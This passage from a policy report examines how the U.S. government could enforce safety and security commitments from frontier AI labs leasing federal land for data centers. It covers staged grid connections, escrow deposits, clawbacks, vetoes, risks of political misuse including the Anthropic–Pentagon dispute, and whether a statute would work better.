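The calculation assumes that a lab weighs only money. Managers also worry about their jobs, their reputations and the anger of their staff, so a smaller penalty might be enough. Neglect, such as forgetting to update an access list, is the most common kind of breach in the public record and usually involves no calculation at all. For neglect, a moderate penalty that arrives quickly and predictably probably works better than a huge one, because it persuades the company to assign someone to the job. The very large penalties are for deliberate breaches that a lab tries to hide.

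### Why shutting off the power is a weak threat

The government could seemingly impose an $800 million penalty by shutting down the hypothetical campus for about seven weeks, since the campus loses $500 million for each month that its chips sit idle.

But most of the people it would hurt have done nothing wrong. By then, hospitals, banks, software companies and federal agencies may depend on models that run at the campus. The utility that built lines for the campus would lose its largest customer for seven weeks, and the lab's rivals would take its customers. Officials would have to explain all this to the public, perhaps over a breach that had not yet harmed anyone. Even ZTE, a foreign company that had lied to the government, got its American suppliers back three months after the Commerce Department cut them off.

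A lab can predict that officials will hesitate to shut down a running data center. If it expects a one in four chance of being caught and only a one in ten chance that officials would then order the shutdown, a shutdown that would cost it $800 million deters only breaches worth less than $20 million to it.

The department should still be able to cut power in an emergency, for example if a model at the site were attacking other computers and the lab could not stop it. The cutoff would last as long as the danger does. The lease should treat it as a safety measure, separate from any penalty, so that officials do not have to prove a breach first.

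### Holding back what the lab has not yet received

The simplest alternative is to grant energy, land and permits in stages and stop if the lab breaks its safety commitments. A later stage has no customers yet, so withholding it mainly harms the lab.

The Energy Department has done this with loans. In 2010, it agreed to lend $529 million in stages to Fisker, an electric carmaker. Fisker missed its targets, and the department stopped paying in 2011, after lending $192 million. It eventually recovered about $53 million, so it lost about $139 million, but it never lent the remaining $337 million.

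Wisconsin had a similar experience with Foxconn. In 2017, the state offered the company up to $2.85 billion in tax credits for a factory complex with 13,000 workers. The credits depended on hiring and investment, so the state did not pay them when Foxconn missed its hiring targets. In 2021, the two sides agreed on a smaller project with credits of up to $80 million. Local governments had less protection because they had bought land and built roads before Foxconn hired anyone. Microsoft has since built its Fairwater data center on part of the land.

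Staging works as long as the company still wants the next stage. Once the last block of a campus has power, the government has nothing left to withhold, and the chance of a later expansion may be too distant to influence the lab.

### Escrow and fixed damages

The government can keep some influence over a lab after its data center is running by having the lab deposit money with a bank, which returns it if the lab keeps its safety commitments. The Commerce Department lifted its supply ban on ZTE the day the company put $400 million in escrow. A company is most willing to hand over money when it urgently needs something, so the government should ask for the deposit before the data center gets power.

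An escrow also shifts the burden of delay from the government to the lab. If a bank pays the government soon after a final decision, the lab has to sue to get the money back, so it has the incentive to hurry.

A deposit can be returned in stages, as it is under federal mining law. Coal operators post a bond before they dig, and regulators release 60% of it once the operator has refilled and regraded the land. They hold the rest until plants are growing again. After some operators went bankrupt, states found that the bonds covered only part of the cleanup, so setting the size of a deposit matters as much as requiring one.

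The contract also has to state how much of the deposit the government may take for each breach. CFIUS regulations have allowed agreements to include fixed damages since December 2008. The amount must be a reasonable estimate of the harm to national security, and the agreement must let CFIUS accept less if the breach was minor. None of the nine penalties on CFIUS's public list is a claim for fixed damages, so there is little public record of their use.

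Courts also limit fixed damages. In *Priebe & Sons v. United States* (1947), a company had agreed to pay fixed damages if it did not have its dried eggs inspected by a certain date. It missed that date but delivered the eggs on time. The Supreme Court refused to enforce the payment because missing the inspection date could not have caused any loss.

This rule makes deterrence harder. If a breach has a one in four chance of being detected, the penalty has to be four times the gain to make up for it, but fixed damages have to reflect the harm. For theft of model weights, the two amounts might be close, since a stolen frontier model could easily cause hundreds of millions of dollars of harm. But a court would probably strike down a clause that charged $800 million for a late report. Smaller breaches should therefore carry modest fixed amounts, and most of the deterrence should come from withholding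 benefits the lab has not yet earned, which courts are less likely to treat as a penalty. Part of the deposit could work this way too, as extra rent that the department refunds to a tenant with a clean record.

### Clawbacks under the CHIPS Act

A clawback lets the government recover help it has already given. The CHIPS Act limits grant recipients' expansion in countries such as China for ten years, and a chip maker that breaks this limit must return the full grant. It can also lose the grant for joint research or technology licensing with certain foreign entities. The Commerce Department combines clawbacks with staged payments, paying most grants as companies reach construction and production milestones.

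The main test of these terms came when the government changed its own plan. Intel had won a grant of up to $7.9 billion and had received $2.2 billion of it by early 2025. In August, the Trump administration converted the unpaid part, along with money from another program, into a stake of about 10% in the company. The agreement also canceled the clawback and profit-sharing terms on the $2.2 billion Intel already had. Intel had not broken those terms, but both sides preferred a new deal, and the public lost a protection that Congress had not specifically voted to remove.

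Clawbacks have another weakness when the government's help lets a data center open sooner. The department can demand the return of a grant, but it cannot take back six months of early operation. It would have to set a price for those months in the lease and then collect it from a company that had already spent the income. A deposit avoids the collection problem because the government already holds the money.

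### Losing the next site

The government could also bar a lab from new federal sites for several years. Federal agencies already bar contractors from new contracts, usually for up to three years. In November 2012, after BP agreed to plead guilty over the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, the Environmental Protection Agency suspended it from new federal contracts. Existing contracts continued, so BP kept supplying fuel to the military. BP sued, and the agency lifted the suspension in March 2014 in return for promises on ethics and safety. Within a week, BP bid for new oil leases in the Gulf of Mexico.

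The suspension got BP to accept new obligations without interrupting its existing work. It mattered to BP because the company wanted leases that only the government could sell. A ban from federal sites would matter less to a lab that can build its next campus in Texas. If the lab sees a 50% chance of wanting another federal site, and that site would be worth $1.5 billion to it, a ban costs it about $750 million on average. If it expects never to come back, the ban costs it nothing. Exclusion is also awkward for the government because there are few labs, and it may need a particular lab's models for its own work.

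### Signatures from executives

An executive who signs a false statement can be prosecuted personally while the data center keeps running. Lying to a federal agency carries up to five years in prison. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after the Enron and WorldCom accounting scandals, sets a prison term of up to 20 years for chief executives who willfully certify false financial reports.

Convictions are hard to get because a chief executive can usually argue that subordinates hid the problem. Richard Scrushy, who ran the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to stand trial under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. A jury acquitted him in 2005, even though all five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to taking part in a huge accounting fraud and several testified against him.

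The requirement is still worth including because it adds little burden and affects conduct before anything goes wrong. The chief executive can also require each manager below to sign. The certificate should state specific facts, such as "no more than 50 people had access to Covered Weights this quarter," rather than a general claim that the lab's security is effective.

### A veto share

The government received a golden share in U.S. Steel when Nippon Steel bought the company in June 2025. Under its terms, U.S. Steel needs the president's consent to move its headquarters from Pittsburgh, move production abroad, cut promised investment or close certain plants early, among other things. The share carries no right to profits.

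The government used this power within three months. In September 2025, U.S. Steel planned to stop processing steel slabs at its plant in Granite City, Illinois. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company that the president would not allow it. U.S. Steel dropped the plan that month, and the government did not have to prove a breach, calculate damages or close a mill.

That speed makes a veto attractive for decisions that are hard to reverse. At a lab, these might include moving model weights overseas, selling control of the company or dismissing the security officer. The government would not need a share in the company to have this veto, because a lease can require the department's written consent for a short list of decisions.

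A veto only blocks decisions that somebody announces, so it does nothing about a neglected access list or a hidden test result. It can also be misused. The Granite City dispute was mainly about jobs, and a president with a general veto over a lab could use it to influence the output of the lab's models on political topics. A lab should therefore resist a broad veto, and a veto limited to a narrow list of decisions would be easier for the government to defend in court.

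### A schedule for the campus

The schedule below combines several of these remedies for the hypothetical campus. The campus is on Energy Department land and gets its grid connection through a substation that the department controls. The connection is worth $1.5 billion more to the lab than the turbines it could have bought instead. The lab installs its chips in four equal blocks, six months apart, and the department connects each block when it is ready. Connecting each block is therefore worth about $375 million to the lab. The schedule is meant to keep more than $800 million at stake throughout.

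| Stage | Value of the connections still to come | Deposit at the bank | Total the lab could lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lease signed | $1.5 billion | None | $1.5 billion |
| Block 1 opens | $1.125 billion | None | $1.125 billion |
| Block 2 opens, month 6 | $750 million | $100 million | $850 million |
| Block 3 opens, month 12 | $375 million | $475 million | $850 million |
| Block 4 opens, month 18 | None | $850 million | $850 million |
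| Month 60, or earlier if the lab removes all Covered Weights | None | Bank returns the balance with interest | None |

The lab makes each payment before the department connects the block. The lease should make each later connection conditional on compliance, not a right the lab already holds. Otherwise the lab could argue that withholding a block amounts to suspending an existing authorization, which the permitting law of December 2026 restricts. The lease should also promise that the department will not cut off a running block over a breach, except in an emergency. Lenders will want that promise, and few labs would believe a threat to cut off a running block anyway.

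The consequences rise with the seriousness of the breach:

| Breach | Consequence |
|---|---|
| First late report, if the lab corrects it without prompting | A written finding, which counts against the lab later |
| Any further late report | $1 million for each day of delay |
| Neglect, such as too many people with access to weights | $25 million and a 30-day remediation plan |
| Lab misses the deadline in its plan | The next block waits, which costs the lab about $125 million a month; after block 4, the bank pays the department $25 million a month |
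| Hidden breach, false record or false certificate | All remaining connections and the whole deposit, plus a three-year ban from new federal sites |

The department would follow CFIUS's procedure, giving the lab 20 business days to answer a notice and then deciding within another 20. The bank would pay on that decision, and the lab could sue afterward. If the lab neglected its physical security and missed the deadline for repairs, the department could bring in its own guards and access managers at the lab's expense. This would work like a receivership limited to the building's security, and the lab would keep running its models.

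The deposit costs the lab much less than the amount deposited. If the bank pays 4% interest and the lab's money would otherwise earn 9%, the deposit costs the lab about $163 million over the five years. A letter of credit, in which a bank promises to pay the department on demand, would probably cost less for a lab with good credit. If the lab also estimates a 2% chance each year that the department will wrongly take the full deposit, that adds $17 million a year.

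Better detection would save more than it costs. If resident monitors and an outside auditor raised the chance of detection to one in two, the department could lower its target from $850 million to $425 million. The lab would need no deposit until block 3, and the deposit's cost would fall to about $76 million. The two monitors would cost about $3 million over the same period, so the lab has a financial reason to want them.

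After paying for the larger deposit, the lab still gains about $1.3 billion from the bargain. That easily covers the security measures, the reports and the testers' access. But it would cover only one 30-day release delay for a model that brings in $1 billion a month, and the lab will probably release many models in five years. The department should therefore start the 30-day hold when testers first get a nearly finished model, so that it usually ends before the lab is ready to release.

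## Failures on the government's side, and the case for a statute instead

The schedule of connections and deposits for the hypothetical campus depends on officials connecting each block on time, punishing real breaches and using their power over the site for nothing else. Both the lab and the public have reason to doubt all of this.

### Policies that change with the president

A five-year agreement runs through at least one presidential inauguration. A new administration might withdraw the help, just as Executive Order 14141 was revoked within months, and a lab that fears losing the help will promise less in return.

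A new administration might also stop enforcing the duties, and a lab that expects this will promise more than it intends to do. Suppose a lease requires a lab to spend $400 million on shielded rooms in the third year, and the lab sees a 50% chance that the government won't enforce the requirement by then. The lab will count the duty as a $200 million cost when it bids, and it will put off ordering the shielding.

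The lab can't easily wait for a friendlier president before signing, because idle chips cost it too much. Once the campus has power, though, the lab loses little by waiting, and it can dispute a finding of breach until the officials who made it have left. The Boeing case similarly began under one administration and ended on easier terms under the next.

The law gives companies some protection when the government goes back on a deal. In the 1980s, federal regulators persuaded healthy savings banks to take over failing ones by letting them count an accounting item, "supervisory goodwill," toward the capital they had to hold. Congress ended this in 1989, and some of the banks collapsed. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court held that the government had to pay damages. Congress was free to change the law, but the government had agreed to bear the cost if it did. A lease could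 include the same promise, though a lab might wait a long time for the money, since Glendale Federal, one of the banks in the case, was still in court over the amount in 2004.

The public has no matching right. A lab will not sue an official who releases it from a testing duty, and outsiders can rarely enforce a government contract. In *Astra USA v. Santa Clara County* (2011), the Supreme Court held that a county could not sue drug makers for overcharging its clinics in breach of the companies' price agreements with the federal government.

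Congress could set the terms itself by passing a statute that lets the Energy Department lease land to frontier developers only with testing and security duties attached, and requires it to notify Congress before waiving any of those duties. A president could not repeal such a law by order, but might decline to enforce it. The law requiring ByteDance to sell TikTok took effect on 19 January 2025, two days after the Supreme Court upheld it. On 20 January, President Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce it, and he kept extending that instruction until a deal closed a year later.

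Completed construction survives a change of policy better than a continuing duty does, because an administration is unlikely to tear out shielding that a lab has already paid for. The lease should therefore require the expensive construction before the first block gets power.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Officials can also use their power over a company to get something unrelated to safety or security at a site. A lab weighing that risk would look first at Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

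American defense and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The company's terms for military customers allowed offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that the Pentagon at first saw no security risk in these limits. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025.

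That fall, the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous killing. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

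On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March.

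Emil Michael, the under secretary who wrote the Pentagon's justification, argued that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. He also objected that the company wanted to approve operational decisions, and later said its leaders had told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time for an exception to a limit. In his memo, he complained of an "increasingly hostile manner through the press" and of an Anthropic executive who had questioned Claude's use in an operation.

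The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which supported the government in court, accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. But it thinks a company cannot become embedded in military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations." This is a serious argument, because voters can remove a president who misuses force but can't remove a software supplier, and a commander under attack can't wait for a supplier's permission.

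Anthropic replied that it had no such control. Its limits existed only in the contract, and it could not see the Pentagon's prompts, or change or shut down a model once the military had installed it. It argued that the government was punishing it for its views.

### Two courts, two answers

Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in the California case on 27 August. By then the government had backed away from its claim that the company had a back door into deployed models. Lin held that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair process before acting. She also found the Pentagon had exceeded its authority under the statute, which concerns sabotage or subversion by an "adversary." She noted that Hegseth had threatened to treat the company as essential to national security only days before he declared it a threat.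 The government plans to appeal (Stanciuc 2026, *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*).

On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation that the Pentagon had made under a different law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The majority found that the Pentagon "had ample support" for treating Claude's presence in its information systems as a security risk (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the majority also thought that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make the model unreliable in military operations, and it rejected Anthropic's free speech and due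 process claims. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions."

Both rulings can stand because they concern different statutes. If both do, the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its own systems, including contractors' work on them, but could not enforce the wider ban on doing business with Anthropic. But the courts disagree about the Constitution, since one found retaliation in largely the same events and the other did not.

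On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he skipped the notice Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending in mid-November (Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, Morse (2026) argues that the full court will probably take the case because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

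### What a tenant could expect

The dispute reached the Energy Department within days. The NNSA, which later chose Amentum for Savannah River, told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's models and sent the company stop-work orders. If Anthropic had already installed $30 billion of chips on a federal site, refusing the Pentagon would have been much harder. A lab could also accept a safety duty from one department and then be punished by another for being too cautious.

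In June 2026, the government used its power over Anthropic again, this time citing safety. The Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend foreign nationals' access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Officials worried that users could bypass the safeguards that limit what the models do in cybersecurity. Anthropic withdrew both models for everyone.

This was the first known use of export controls in this way, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*. Anthropic called the flaw narrow and complained that it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. Commerce lifted the order on 30 June, and in his letter Secretary Howard Lutnick cited steps the company had agreed to take, according to Asokan (2026), *US Lifts Export Limitations On Anthropic AI Models*.

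The officials may have been right about the danger, but outsiders could not tell without seeing their evidence. Anthropic itself accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments if it does so through a "statutory process" that is transparent and "grounded in technical facts," according to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026).

Published terms would give a tenant some protection. The Energy Department could publish a standard lease that listed every duty, its purpose and the penalty for breach, and promise to use its remedies only to enforce those duties. A lab could then show a court or the press that a demand to relax its limits on military use appeared nowhere in the lease. The department could use a confidential annex for details that would help a thief.

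The protection has gaps. The Pentagon and the Commerce Department acted under their own statutes, which a lease with the Energy Department would not override, and an official can apply pressure by phone without leaving a record. The lease could state that another agency's designation is no reason to withhold a connection, but the D.C. Circuit's ruling suggests that courts may defer to a department that claims a national security need. According to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by the technology trade association CCIA, the ruling leaves contractors less certain about what counts as a supply-chain risk. A lab that shares this worry will want more in return for moving onto government land.

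### Officials who need the company

Dependence on a lab's models can also make the government too lenient, so that it hesitates to take the lab's deposit over a late incident report. The government still wanted Anthropic's models after the Pentagon formally designated the company a risk. The next day, 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about their draft contract: "I think we are very close here." In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its Mythos model, and news reports said the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use it.

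The Air Force had a similar difficulty with Boeing. In July 2003, it suspended three Boeing units from new contracts because the company had obtained thousands of pages of a competitor's documents during a contest to launch military satellites. It then granted waivers for launches it needed and lifted the suspension after 20 months.

The pressure to be lenient is stronger when the government has a stake in the company's success. If the government held 10% of a lab, as it does of Intel, every penalty would lower the value of its own shares. The Energy Department would also collect rent from the data center. Officials who favor a lab as a national champion against China could defend leniency as patriotic.

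The usual remedy is an independent enforcer. The Atomic Energy Commission once both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Critics thought the promotion weakened the regulation, and in 1974 Congress gave the regulatory work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The Energy Department could likewise lease the land while a separate body decided whether a lab had broken its promises. A separate body would also protect labs from unfair findings. In June, the Pentagon reviewed its own designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk and upheld it, according to Miller (2026), *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*.

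Independence is hard to preserve, however. In June 2025, President Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, without giving a cause. A separate body also needs its own budget and access to the monitors' reports, or the landlord will control what it learns.

Insiders can sometimes sue when officials won't. Under the False Claims Act, a person who knows a company has cheated the government out of money can sue on the government's behalf and usually keeps 15% to 30% of the recovery. Congress could extend that right to false certificates under AI leases. The Justice Department could still end many of these suits, because the Supreme Court held in *United States ex rel. Polansky v. Executive Health Resources* (2023) that the department can seek dismissal over the insider's objection.

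### States and departments that undercut one another

A state that attracts a data center gets the construction work and perhaps some tax revenue, while a stolen or dangerous model would do most of its harm elsewhere. So each state has a reason to demand fewer safety commitments than its neighbors. If the Carnegie study's estimate for a 100-megawatt site scales up, a typical state tax package would be worth about $3.4 billion to a 1-gigawatt site, compared with $1.3 billion for federal land that saves two months. A tenant on federal land avoids some of the same taxes, which narrows the gap, but a state with generous tax breaks and no safety conditions could still offer a better deal than a federal site with many conditions.

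Federal departments can undercut one another too. If the Energy Department required model testing and the Army did not, labs would prefer the Army's bases. Equal terms for all applicants would prevent this and stop officials from offering a favored lab an easier deal. The president could order every department that leases land to use the same agreement.

States are harder to coordinate. In 2019, Kansas and Missouri agreed to stop paying companies to move across the state line that divides Kansas City. But in December 2025, the Kansas City Chiefs football team announced that it would leave Missouri for a new stadium in Kansas, financed largely by state bonds.

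Congress has more power over states than states have over one another. In 1984, it passed a law to withhold some highway money from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol, and by 1988 every state had a drinking age of 21. It could similarly withhold energy funds from states that give tax breaks to frontier developers without requiring model testing. But a Congress willing to do that could simply require developers to test their models.

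Equal terms also have a drawback, because a lab with poor security needs closer supervision than a careful one. The standard agreement should therefore let the department add inspections after a bad finding, using criteria it publishes beforehand.

### Why a general law might be better

A bargain binds only the companies that accept it, and those may be the ones that least need to be bound. Suppose the government's help is worth $1.5 billion to each of two labs. One already protects its weights well and would spend $300 million more to meet the terms. The other has neglected security and would have to spend $2 billion. Only the careful lab signs, so the public gains an inspector at the safer company but not at the more dangerous one.

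Infrastructure bargains also tend to favor large firms. A company that can finance a gigawatt campus and an $850 million deposit gets its power early, while a smaller competitor waits in the ordinary queue. Developers could reduce this advantage by renting space on a federal site to several smaller labs, each with its own agreement. A statute can account for firm size more directly, as California's does by applying most of its duties only to the largest developers.

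A legislature also debates its rules in public, whereas officials and a lab would settle many of theirs in private. The CFIUS record shows how little outsiders may learn about an agreement even after a company breaks it. Turner Lee and West, two Brookings Institution scholars, make a related case for public oversight in *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*, which rejects construction bans as a way of holding companies accountable.

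Defenders of the bargain can point out that the Energy Department could start right away, because its leasing statutes already allow terms that promote national security, while Congress has not passed a general law on frontier models. A contract can also go further than a law probably would. The state laws now in force do not give government testers access to models. If a statute barred every lab from releasing a model for 30 days, labs that had never agreed to the delay would have a stronger First Amendment case than a tenant that had accepted it in exchange for land.

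An administration can make a bargain quickly because it doesn't need Congress, but the next administration can end it just as easily. A law is more durable, but it can also be misused. Both of the Pentagon's designations of Anthropic relied on statutes whose broad wording let the secretary argue that a contract dispute was a security threat. A general AI law would need narrow definitions and a right for affected companies to respond before the government acts.

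Negotiated commitments can also come first and a statute later. Agencies negotiated CFIUS mitigation agreements for years before Congress wrote them into the statute in 2007, and by then officials knew which terms worked. A lab that has accepted testing under a lease would have a commercial reason to support a law that imposed the same duty on its rivals.

Some duties, such as testing models before release, do little good unless every lab has them, because a dangerous model from a lab that refused the bargain does just as much harm. These duties belong in a general law as soon as Congress will pass one. Shielded rooms and government vetting of staff depend on a particular building and on federal help, so they suit a lease even if a general law exists.

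### No conditions, or no help

Others want the government to provide the help without conditions on models. They fear that China will build faster. China added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, mostly solar and wind, while the United States added about 50. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety." On this view, every inspection and negotiation gives a rival time, and a lab that dislikes the terms may build abroad.

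Some conditions slow labs down more than others. An access list or a quarterly inspection does not delay a data center's opening, and a lab does not help the United States stay ahead if it lets Chinese hackers copy its weights. CNAS shares the concern about speed and warns that delays will push companies to build overseas, yet it wants the Energy Department to put security first in choosing sites and to go beyond commercial standards. The objection is much stronger against a hold on releases, which delays the lab directly and has no effect on a Chinese competitor. Defenders of a hold have to argue that avoiding a dangerous release is worth the delay.

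At the other extreme, some critics want the government to withhold the help altogether. The AI Now Institute's *Restrict Data Centers on Federal Land* argues that there is little justification for giving public land to private technology firms, because the AI boom has brought no clear public benefit and nobody has settled how to supply data centers reliably with the resources they need. A promise to test models would not answer this objection, because it would not help a community that is short of water or people who want the land left as it is.

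If the government refused all help, it would spare the land, but labs could still build on private sites, and the government would give up one of its few ways to get promises from them without a new law. That loss matters less to someone who expects officials to waive the promises anyway.
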